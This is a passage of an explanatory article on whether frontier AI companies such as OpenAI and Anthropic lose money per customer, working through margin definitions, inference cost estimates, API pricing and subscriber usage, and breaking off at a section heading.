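# Can Large AI Companies Become Profitable? Losses per Customer, Model Costs and Definitions of Profit

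## The claim that AI companies lose money on every customer

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models and sell access to them. They have made very large losses even as their sales have grown very fast. Critics, the best known of whom is the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, argue that these companies lose money on every customer, so adding customers increases their losses. The companies reply that they already earn a margin on serving customers and that the losses come from developing the next model. Which side is right matters to anyone who lends to the companies, buys their shares or builds a product on their models. The answer depends heavily on which costs are counted against which revenue.

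### What the companies sell, and why each answer costs money

Consumers who pay are usually on a flat monthly fee. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its standard Claude subscription and $100 to $200 for the larger one, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Software developers and businesses more often buy metered access through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests to the model. They pay by the token, a small piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Most users pay nothing. In February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, a newsletter article whose author criticises both Zitron and the AI industry.

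Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. The model produces a reply one token at a time, and each token requires a new round of calculation on specialised chips, which someone has to buy, power and cool. Chip capacity used for one request can't serve another at the same time, so requests that use more tokens cost more to serve. A quick question may need a few hundred tokens, whereas a coding agent that reads files, writes a program, tests it and starts again can use millions.

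With ordinary software, such as a word processor, each extra copy costs the company almost nothing once the program is written, so almost all the revenue from one more customer is surplus. DSHR's Blog (2025) gives this as the reason for Microsoft's gross margin of 70 percent. A flat monthly fee suits such a business. Zitron, in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, adds the example of a gym, which can sell memberships because it knows roughly what a month of staffing, electricity and worn equipment will cost. An AI company's monthly costs are much less predictable, because one subscriber makes an occasional search while another has the model rework a whole codebase for the same fee.

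### The critics' argument

In the Carnegie Endowment interview *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Ed Zitron traced the start of his campaign to June 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. In a later text, reposted as *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, he wrote that OpenAI "loses money on every single paying customer" and that more subscribers make it burn cash faster. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu described Zitron as the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across, but found that most of the numbers in Zitron's posts do not connect to a coherent argument.

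In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Pluralistic, 2025), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues that AI companies' losses are unlike the early losses of Amazon and the web, a comparison often made in the companies' defense. He says AI has become more expensive to run with each generation of technology and less profitable with each new customer, whereas the reverse was true of those earlier businesses.

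Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The direct cost of serving a customer, mostly computing, is higher than the price the customer pays.
2. That cost rises with use, because every further answer needs further computing.
3. Customers would leave if the company raised its prices enough to close the gap.
4. Therefore growth deepens the losses, and the company lasts only as long as investors keep paying.

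The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. Premise 2 is true, but it does not produce a loss by itself. When the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit, Zitron (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that the company's costs still "increase linearly with revenue". Costs can do that at a profitable company. If every extra dollar of sales adds 60 cents of cost, the company keeps 40 cents. It loses money on extra sales only if each dollar of them adds more than a dollar of cost.

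Premise 2 does establish that nobody can count on the cost disappearing. DSHR's Blog relays an argument that falling prices for older models help little, because people want the best model available, and the best model always costs about the same per token. The number of tokens per task also keeps rising. If the cost per token halves but the model uses twice as many tokens, the task costs the same as before.

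### Customer, answer and model generation

Economists and investors use the term "unit economics" for the revenue and direct cost of one unit of business. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people on both sides switch units without saying so.

The revenue from a single answer is the number of tokens times the price per token, and the direct cost is the computing that produced them. Zitron gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 as $25 per million output tokens. At that price, a 300-word reply (about 400 tokens) brings in one cent, not counting the smaller charge for the text the customer sends. Whether the reply is profitable depends on what the computing cost Anthropic, which the price list does not show.

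Under a flat fee, whether a company makes or loses money on a customer depends on how much that customer uses the service. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent to produce. A subscriber who asks for 500 answers costs the company $5 and leaves it $15, while one who asks for 4,000 costs it $40 and loses it $20. With nine light users for every heavy one, the company still makes an average of $11.50 per subscriber, although an outsider who examined only the heavy user's account would see a large loss. People on the free plan bring in no subscription revenue, so the company loses money on them unless enough of them later subscribe or look at advertisements.

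A model generation is one flagship model and the period in which it earns revenue before a successor replaces it. A generation is profitable if the model earns more, after serving costs, than everything the company spent on developing it. A model with a large margin on each reply can still fail to repay its development if a rival overtakes it within months. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that this happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.

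Doctorow's two complaints need separate answers, because each generation of models can cost more to develop than the last while each new paying customer still adds to profit.

A related mistake is to divide a company's total spending by its revenue. DSHR's Blog calculated that OpenAI, which had lost $5 billion on revenue of $4 billion, spent $2.25 for each dollar it took in. The division is correct, but the $9 billion in spending includes research salaries, offices and training, the computation that produces a new model, so the result doesn't show how much the next dollar of revenue will cost.

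### The companies' reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company already made money on inference and would be "a very profitable company" without the cost of training (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). In a later interview covered by Search Engine Journal, he said OpenAI would reach profit much earlier if it were not expanding its training budget so aggressively, and that worry would be reasonable only if the company had large amounts of computing it could not sell at a profit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made a similar case about successive generations of models. In Sevilla and colleagues' summary, both men argue that each model earns back its own development cost, and that the company shows a loss because it is already paying for a bigger one.

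In the same form as the critics' argument:

1. Customers, taken together, pay more than it costs to serve them.
2. Developing a model costs the same whether one million people use it or a hundred million.
3. The losses arise because the company spends more on the next model than the present ones earn, in the expectation that the next will earn more.
4. Therefore growth shrinks the losses, and profit arrives once the surplus from serving overtakes the development bill.

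The two first premises contradict each other, and accounts can settle which is right. OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, which Zitron himself published, support the companies on this point. The Obsolete article calculates a gross margin of 43 percent from them. Premise 3 is weaker because it treats research spending as something the company could cut, yet Altman also said at the August dinner that OpenAI "will be always training the next thing". He thought the company could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to, but nobody has tried this.

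In November 2026, Zitron (2026) still argued in *Running Dry* that the economics of AI "don't really make sense", but with more emphasis on the money that OpenAI must keep raising from investors.

### From revenue to net result

Income statements start with revenue and subtract one group of costs at a time. The SEC's *Income Statement Building Blocks*, a teaching sheet by staff of the US securities regulator, shows this for a small business with revenue of $835,000. Subtracting the $250,000 cost of the goods it sold leaves a gross profit of $585,000. Subtracting operating expenses of $210,000 leaves an operating profit of $375,000, and interest and tax reduce that to a net income of $291,000.

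Suppose a hypothetical AI company has revenue of 100, in any currency. It spends 35 on computing for paying users, 25 on computing for free users, 80 on research and training, and 20 on everything else, such as marketing and administration. It has also raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. When its shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Accountants call this a fair-value charge. This year the charge is 30. The example leaves out interest and tax.

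| Level | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | 100 |
| Left after serving paying users | 100 − 35 | 65 |
| Gross profit, after serving free users too | 65 − 25 | 40 |
| Operating result, after research and other costs | 40 − 80 − 20 | −60 |
| Net result, after the fair-value charge | −60 − 30 | −90 |

The 65 in the second row is the compute margin, the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the computing cost of paying users only. Gross margin subtracts the whole direct cost of delivering the product, which here leaves 40 percent of revenue. The operating result subtracts all running costs, including research. The net result also includes financing items and tax.

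An executive of this company could truthfully say that 65 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after the cost of serving paying customers. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the company spends $1.60 for every dollar it earns, or that its loss was nearly as large as its sales. Real companies report similar gaps. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion, while its net loss was $38.5 billion (Prof G Media, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $42 billion for the same year, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026). Some companies also publish adjusted results, which leave out costs they choose to exclude.

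Companies account for the cost of free users differently. OpenAI counts the computing for non-paying users as part of its cost of revenue, while Anthropic lists it separately among operating expenses, according to a report by The Information that Obsolete quotes. If the imaginary company followed Anthropic's practice, its gross margin would rise from 40 to 65 percent, but its operating loss would stay at 60. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used 40 to 50 percent of its inference computing in 2025 for free users, close to the 25 out of 60 in the example. A comparison of two companies' gross margins can therefore be misleading unless it accounts for where each company records this cost.

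### When growth helps and when it hurts

The logic of growth is the same for chatbots as for garden ornaments. The textbook chapter *7.2 Breakeven Analysis* uses a maker of birdbaths with fixed costs of $18,000, which it must pay however many it sells. Each birdbath sells for $100 and leaves $80 after its own direct cost, so the firm breaks even at 225 birdbaths. In general:

break-even volume = fixed costs ÷ (price − direct cost per unit)

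If the direct cost is above the price, the denominator of that fraction is negative, and the firm cannot break even at any sales volume. It loses money on each birdbath and still has to cover the $18,000.

The imaginary AI company keeps 40 of every 100 in revenue after serving costs and has 100 in research and other costs. If those other costs stay fixed and the margin holds, it breaks even at revenue of 250, where serving costs 150 and the remaining 100 covers the rest. If its serving costs were twice as high, it would spend 120 to earn 100, and its operating loss would grow from 120 at revenue of 100 to 150 at revenue of 250. Growth alone can eliminate an operating loss when the gross margin is positive, but not in this second case, which is the one critics describe.

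Growth may not make the first company profitable. If competition forces it to raise research spending in step with revenue, then at revenue of 250 it spends 200 on research and loses 120, twice what it lost at the start. Some readers of Obsolete raised this concern after the OpenAI leak. They argued that a model goes stale within months, so research is a cost of delivering the product and should be subtracted when calculating gross margin. The author replied that this is a different argument from Zitron's original one, and that seems right. A cost can recur every year without rising with each customer, as the cost of a newspaper's newsroom does. Reclassifying research also wouldn't change the total loss. The readers' worry still applies in one respect, because revenue has to grow faster than research spending for years, and a healthy gross margin is no evidence that it will. The author conceded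 that nothing guarantees such growth, though the companies project it and raise money on the projection. A reader then asked how fast a model's advantage over its rivals decays, and how fast revenue would have to grow to outpace that.

Gross margin is an average, but the effect of growth depends on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer or producing one more answer. This can differ a good deal from the average cost. A company that has already rented its chips for the year can answer an extra question in a quiet hour for little more than the cost of the electricity. At a busy hour, when every chip is occupied, answering the same question requires renting more chips or making somebody wait. The mix of customers can also change. If the next million subscribers all resemble the heavy user above, the company will lose money on each of them, even if the average subscriber was profitable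 before.

Based on figures in the Obsolete article, OpenAI's revenue rose by about $9.4 billion between 2024 and 2025, and its cost of revenue rose by about $4.9 billion. Each added dollar of sales therefore came with about 52 cents of added direct cost. This is a rough estimate of marginal cost, averaged over very different products, and it doesn't rule out that some subscribers cost far more than they pay.

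Raising prices is the simplest alternative to seeking more volume for a company with a negative gross margin. The company that spends 120 to earn 100 would cover its serving costs by charging 20 percent more, if no customers left. Microsoft took a related step in June 2026, when it moved its coding assistant GitHub Copilot from a fixed allowance of requests to charges based on use. But some prices have fallen recently. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices on their newest models by as much as half, according to a September 2026 bulletin from The Information quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume?* The article interprets falling prices for a product that is becoming more expensive to create as a sign of weak demand. That may be right, but the rising cost in the bulletin is the cost of building data centers, and the cost of an individual answer can fall while total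 construction spending rises. For the original imaginary company, which spends 60 to earn 100, halving prices with no other change would turn a gross profit of 40 into a gross loss of 10. If the cost of serving also halved, its margin would return to 40 percent.

Whether AI companies lose money on each customer depends a lot on efficiency. Better chips and software lower the cost per token, and Sevilla and colleagues think running models could become many times cheaper each year. Longer answers and agents that work for hours use more tokens, which offsets some of these savings.

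The mix of customers also affects profit. Free users begin to bring in revenue when they subscribe or, to a lesser extent, when they see advertisements. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising in ChatGPT could bring OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. If the company with serving costs of 120 earned 25 from advertisements, its gross loss of 20 would become a gross profit of 5. It could also limit how much each subscriber uses, or steer people towards smaller models. Zitron describes such measures as making the product worse, and a subscriber who gets fewer answers for the same $20 is in effect paying a higher price.

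## Engineering estimates of what it costs to serve a model

OpenAI's and Anthropic's price lists don't show what it costs to serve their models, but outsiders can estimate it because chip rental prices are public and anyone can measure how fast a chip processes tokens when running a downloadable model. The estimates vary a lot, though most put the cost of metered access well below its price. They depend on assumptions about each model's size and how customers use it.

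### Chip price divided by tokens

The basic calculation is:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of a chip ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)

Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, worked through an example for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has released for download. He started with a $550,000 server containing eight chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a three-year loan at 8 percent interest. With data-center space, power and bandwidth, the server costs about $23,000 a month, or $4 per chip per hour. A benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that each chip can process about 6,000 tokens a second with this model, which is 21.6 million an hour. Wickham assumed that customers would use 75 percent of that capacity, so:

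$4 ÷ (21.6 × 0.75) = $0.25 per million tokens

A chip's hourly price is easy to find, but the number of tokens it can process in an hour is much harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the software, the number of simultaneous users and the length of their conversations.

### From prompt to reply

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models these effects mathematically for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented at $2 an hour.

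Serving a request has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. During decoding, which produces the reply, the chip loads the parameters from its memory again for each new token. For a single user, this loading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can load per second, limits the speed.

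In the simplest case, a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can load 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass over the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds. A single user would get 47 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost nearly $12. But one pass can serve many users' replies at the same time, which engineers call batching. With 100 users, the cost falls to 12 cents. Erdil's formula for this case is:

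chip time per token = the larger of [size of parameters ÷ (users × memory bandwidth)] and [2 × number of parameters ÷ arithmetic speed]

The first term shrinks as users join, while the second stays the same. On an H100 they become equal at about 300 users. Beyond that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost.

Batching makes each token much cheaper to serve on a busy service than on a quiet one running the same model on the same chips. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. The paper's own measurements show an even steeper fall at lower traffic.

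Real costs are higher than 12 cents, partly because providers spread large models over several chips that must exchange data for every token. In Erdil's full model, output from Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is this size, costs 37 cents per million tokens. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen reduces his estimate from 70 cents to 23. He calculates that short prompts should cost about a third as much per token as output, because chips work more efficiently during prefill.

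### Speed, caching and long conversations

A company can speed up each user's reply by spreading the model over more chips and serving fewer users at a time. Each chip then has less to load, but the chips spend more time exchanging data, so each token costs more. Past a certain number of chips, network delays outweigh the gain, and adding chips makes the reply slower. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, costs $1.10 per million output tokens to serve at 116 tokens a second. DeepSeek served its users at 20 to 22 tokens a second, and its published figures imply a cost of about 30 cents. Some customers pay a lot for speed. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the regular price for a fast version of its Opus model.

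While processing a prompt, the chip stores intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache. When a customer sends the same text again, as happens at every turn of a conversation, the company can reuse these results instead of repeating the work, and it passes some of the saving on to the customer. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of new input and 50 cents for input from the cache. Coding agents resend the history of their work at each step, so most of what they send qualifies for the lower price. Nishball and colleagues calculated that their own firm paid an average of 99 cents per million tokens for such work, although the list price for output was $25. Multiplying an agent's total tokens by the list prices would therefore greatly overestimate the revenue.

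Long conversations are expensive even with caching, because the chip has to load the stored results of the whole conversation for each new output token. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, since every user has a different conversation. Erdil calculates it for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At 360 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. Loading that for each of a million output tokens takes about three hours of chip time, or $6.06, before any other cost. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, which would reduce the cost to roughly $1.

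### DeepSeek's published costs

In early 2025 DeepSeek published its serving costs, which AI developers rarely do. The figures cover all requests to its V3 and R1 models through the website, app and API over 24 hours from February 27 to 28. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's text. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, with a peak of 278, each containing eight of Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips would have cost $87,072 for the day.

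DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned by charging for every token at the price of R1, the more expensive model. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices:

| | Tokens | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |

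DeepSeek's exact total for theoretical revenue is $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, a theoretical gross margin of about 85 percent. Many headlines reported a profit margin of 545 percent, but that figure is profit as a share of cost, not revenue.

The disclosure also includes the speed of each server, so the formula gives separate costs for input and output. A server rented for $16 an hour processed 73,700 input tokens a second or produced 14,800 output tokens a second. That comes to about 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. Multiplying these costs by the day's traffic gives almost exactly $87,072, so the published numbers are at least consistent with one another.

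According to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical sum because V3 was cheaper than R1, the company gave discounts at night, and people used the website and app for free. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5 percent of the theoretical sum to pay for the chips, but it didn't publish how much it collected.

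The cost figure is also favorable in some ways. It covers only chip rental, not staff or research. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek moved servers to research and training when demand fell at night, so the figure excludes those hours. Paying for all 278 servers around the clock would have raised the cost by 23 percent. The conversations were also short, with an average of 4,989 tokens stored in memory as the model generated each output token. A coding agent in 2026 may need to store many times that number.

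More recently, the newsletter writer Linas described a transcript of an investor call with DeepSeek's founder. In the transcript, the founder says the company sets prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, roughly a sixfold return on computing cost. That return is close to the 2025 ratio, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

### An estimate of OpenAI's margin on metered access

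OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so estimates of its costs involve more guesswork. In August 2024 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated OpenAI's margin on its API for June of that year, and it republished the analysis with a critical review as FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026). The calculation has four steps:

1. From leaked details of GPT-4's design, it estimated that a million output tokens took 28 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip.
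2. The newer GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o took about 9.8 and 4.9 hours. The month's estimated 530 billion output tokens therefore took 3.4 million chip-hours.
3. OpenAI had to rent twice its average need to cope with the daily peak, and another third to allow for three months of growth. Only 38 percent of the capacity was therefore in use on average.
4. At $1.30 per chip-hour, the bill was $11.6 million. An allowance for more efficient H100 chips reduced it to $10.2 million.

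OpenAI kept about 75 percent of an estimated $41.3 million in revenue. That August, it halved GPT-4o's input price and cut the output price by a third, which lowered the estimated share to 55 percent.

The result is sensitive to the first step. The raw calculation gave 22 hours, and adjustments for imperfect batching and other uncertainties raised it to 28. If the true number had been 56, the June margin would have been about 51 percent. Serving would still have been profitable, so the finding that it made a profit is more reliable than the estimated size of the margin.

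FutureSearch's review admits that the original analysis was wrong to describe API revenue as declining. That revenue grew from about $500 million a year to $3.3 billion within twelve months. The estimated API margin remains unchecked, because OpenAI has never disclosed a margin for the API alone. The closest figure is the compute margin reported by The Information, which rose from about 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent by October 2025. It covers all of OpenAI's paying products, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the estimate.

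The review also found that the method compared the cost of a token with its price but did not account for the number of tokens used per question. Cost and price both fell roughly as expected, but reasoning models use far more tokens per question because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The omission matters most for customers on a flat fee. FutureSearch now considers its original conclusion too optimistic, and notes that Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of only about 30 percent on inference in OpenAI's GPT-5 period.

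### What independent hosts charge

Prices offer another way to estimate costs. When a developer releases a model's parameters for download, other companies can rent chips, run the model and sell access to it. Many of these hosts develop no large models and have no other business to cover losses, so their prices have to exceed their serving costs unless investors make up the difference. If they can sell a model close to the frontier for less than OpenAI or Anthropic charges, those two probably earn a margin on serving as well.

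In November 2026 Wickham compared the prices of 21 companies that sold Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. He used a typical token mix for coding agents, with 20 input tokens for each output token and 95 percent of the input from the cache. The average price per million tokens ranged from 59 cents to $1.81. Six sellers, including Amazon and Moonshot AI itself, charged $1.13.

At Wickham's cost estimate of 25 cents, even the cheapest seller would keep more than half of its revenue. He concluded that per-token prices leave room for a healthy profit and that subsidies are more likely in subscriptions. His estimate is rough because he relied on Claude to work out the hosting costs, left out staff, and used a benchmark speed that may not match the mix of tokens in the price. If 38 percent of capacity were in use, as FutureSearch assumed for OpenAI, the cost would be 49 cents and the cheapest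 seller would have very little left.

Inferring OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs from these prices is also risky. Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to attract customers. The six prices may be identical only because hosts copied Moonshot's price list. The biggest problem is probably that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the size of their models secret. A model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token needs ten times as much arithmetic to process a prompt. A host's price also leaves out the cost of developing the model, which Wickham puts at perhaps several hundred million dollars for Kimi K3.

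The comparison has become less favorable to the frontier companies because their own prices have fallen. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts from June to September. With Wickham's mix of tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2.12 per million tokens in June, nearly twice the common price for Kimi K3. GPT-6.1 Sol, released at the end of September, costs 66 cents, less than Kimi K3 costs at 18 of the 21 sellers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.32. So a host's price no longer shows that OpenAI has a comfortable margin on Sol. Either OpenAI serves the model more cheaply than most hosts serve Kimi K3, or it accepts a thinner margin than they do.

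The effect of the price cuts on margins depends on why the companies made them. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve" than its predecessor. If so, its lower price need not mean a lower margin. Woolf also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are reacting to each other and to cheap Chinese models. For example, OpenAI's 80 percent price cut made its small Luna model better value than a DeepSeek model.

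### Revenue and cost per megawatt

SemiAnalysis, which sells financial models of the AI industry to investors, often makes its estimates per megawatt of electrical capacity because companies lease data centers that way. In August, its *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic could each take in over $100 million a year per megawatt by selling metered access on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Assuming a rent of $3 per chip per hour, the cost would be about $12 million, leaving a margin of 88 percent.

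These figures imply about 457 chips per megawatt, each earning $25 an hour. At the 99 cents per million tokens that SemiAnalysis paid for Opus 4.7, a chip would have to process 7,000 tokens a second continuously to earn that much. That is close to the 6,000 in Wickham's example, so the estimate is physically plausible. But it assumes that paying API customers keep the chips fully used all year, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what a company earns. It also predates the September price cuts. With Wickham's mix, Opus 5.5 costs 30 percent less than Opus 5, so Anthropic needs to sell over 40 percent more tokens per megawatt to earn the same revenue.

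Estimates of actual revenue are much lower. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview quoted by the investor Tunguz that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. This implies a margin of 70 to 80 percent. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter analysis, divided each company's annualized revenue in April 2026 by its entire computing capacity in 2025 and got $21.4 million per megawatt for Anthropic and about $12.6 million for OpenAI. That capacity includes what they use for training and free users. Dividing newer revenue by older capacity also makes both companies look better. Even so, OpenAI's revenue per megawatt was about equal to Patel's estimate of the cost, which leaves little or nothing for salaries and other expenses.

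In SemiAnalysis, Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the first months of 2026. The critics' claim was true of the company not long before. Tunguz, citing The Information, says Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue in 2024.

In Nishball and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek's R1, software improvements alone raised the output of one type of chip from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. The best GB300 setup processed about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup, while each chip cost only about 70 percent more to own and run, so the cost per token was about 90 percent lower. A company with older chips or less refined software would save less.

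Outsiders can't fully check SemiAnalysis's margin estimates, because the firm reserves its simulator for consulting clients and has to guess how the models are built. Its forecasts are easier to test. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) used estimates for each product and customer type to predict that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter.

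The research blog Radio Free Mobile objects that SemiAnalysis's cost figures are too low. This is clearly right for capacity that a company needs at short notice, and SemiAnalysis's own reporting supports it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that SpaceX, which rents out large computing clusters, charges $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, several times their own estimate of $12 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus shows $5.0 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter, and that the company's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

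How much this lowers the margin depends on the share of capacity rented at the higher price. If a company rents four fifths of its serving capacity at $12 million per megawatt and the rest at $40 million, its average cost is $17.6 million per megawatt. With revenue of $50 million per megawatt, its margin falls from 76 to 65 percent, which is still high. On the more expensive capacity, however, the company keeps only $10 million of the $50 million, and it would keep nothing if the rent were $50 million.

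Anthropic's willingness to pay such rents suggests that it expects to earn more than that from the capacity, although it may use some of the capacity for training. In October 2026, Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reported that each server the company connects sooner "could be wildly profitable". That depends on customers continuing to pay enough per token, which is less certain after the price cuts of the preceding months than it was when SemiAnalysis published its $100 million estimate.

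## What customers use compared with what they pay

The engineering estimates suggest that a token sold at list price usually earns a margin. But subscribers pay a flat fee and most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the companies' profit or loss also depends on how many tokens these people use. The evidence comes from people who metered their own accounts, from leaked cloud bills and, since October 2026, from Anthropic's prospectus.

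### Heavy and light subscribers

In 2026 SemiAnalysis bought every subscription that OpenAI and Anthropic sell and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. Anthropic's $200 plan provided up to $8,000 of tokens a month at API prices, and OpenAI's provided about $14,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* notes that the usual guess had been around $2,000.

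Futurism reported the $14,000 as what a fully used subscription costs OpenAI. That is a mistake, because an API price includes OpenAI's margin. SemiAnalysis itself assumed a gross margin of 75 percent on API sales, in a thread that appears in PulseAugur's *AI subscription plans more generous than believed, analysis finds*. At that margin, the full allowance would cost OpenAI $3,500 a month to serve and Anthropic $2,000. Both are still far above the fee, but few subscribers run agents until they hit the limit every week. The share of the allowance at which a subscriber stops being profitable is:

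break-even share = monthly fee ÷ (allowance at API prices × (1 − API margin))

For Anthropic's plan this is $200 ÷ ($8,000 × 0.25), or 10 percent. For OpenAI's it is just under 6 percent. Suppose that 100 people subscribe to Anthropic's plan and use it as follows:

| Subscribers | Share of allowance used | Serving cost each | Profit or loss each | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | $20 | $180 | $10,800 |
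| 30 | 8% | $160 | $40 | $1,200 |
| 8 | 30% | $600 | −$400 | −$3,200 |
| 2 | 100% | $2,000 | −$1,800 | −$3,600 |

The group pays $20,000 and costs $14,800 to serve, so Anthropic keeps $5,200, or 26 percent. This profit would become a loss of $740 if just three of the 60 lightest users began to use their full allowance. If the API margin were 60 percent instead of 75, Anthropic would lose $3,680 on the original group.

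Outsiders don't know how usage varies among subscribers, but figures from Anthropic's prospectus limit how much the average subscriber can cost to serve. The blogger dshr (June 2026) wrote that estimates of the subsidy typically had the companies spending $8 to $14 for each dollar of revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the prospectus, puts subscription revenue at $6.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At $8 per dollar of revenue, serving those subscribers would have cost about $55 billion. Anthropic's total expense for computing and infrastructure in that period, including training, was $18.8 billion. Even if all of that had gone to serving subscribers, the cost would have been about $2.70 per dollar of subscription revenue. Ratios of $8 to $14 could therefore be true of individual heavy users, but not of Anthropic's average subscriber.

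The programmer Simon Willison estimated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he had used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two plans that cost him $100 each. He calls himself a moderately heavy user. To make money on him, the companies would need an API margin of more than 91 percent.

In July 2025 Zitron, in *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, collected more than thirty reports from people whose use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came to at least twice their fee at API prices. Some had used $10,000 of tokens on a $200 plan. He concluded that Anthropic was very likely losing money on every Claude Code customer. The reports don't support that, because they aren't from a random sample of customers. As he acknowledged, they came from people who had chosen to install a usage meter and post the results. Anthropic also doesn't necessarily lose money on a customer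 who uses twice their fee. If the margin on API prices is 75 percent, $400 of tokens costs $100 to serve, which is half of a $200 fee. If the margin is 40 percent, roughly the overall gross margin that Anthropic projected in late 2025, the same tokens cost $240 and Anthropic loses $40.

In January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, the clearest such admission from either company. "People use it much more than we expected", he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). This is compatible with his claim seven months later that OpenAI made money on inference overall, because he was talking about one plan, and an expensive plan mostly attracts people who intend to use it a lot.

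Companies can reduce such losses by limiting use. Anthropic already had limits that reset every five hours, and Zitron wrote that some programmers set alarms at night to avoid wasting a reset. Anthropic added weekly limits on August 28, 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. It expected them to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, it said one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

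In the example above, halving the maximum allowance would affect only two subscribers in a hundred but would raise the profit from $5,200 to $7,200. Anthropic's actual limits remained generous. SemiAnalysis ran its test after they were introduced and could still get usage worth 40 times the fee.

### Anthropic's Amazon bills

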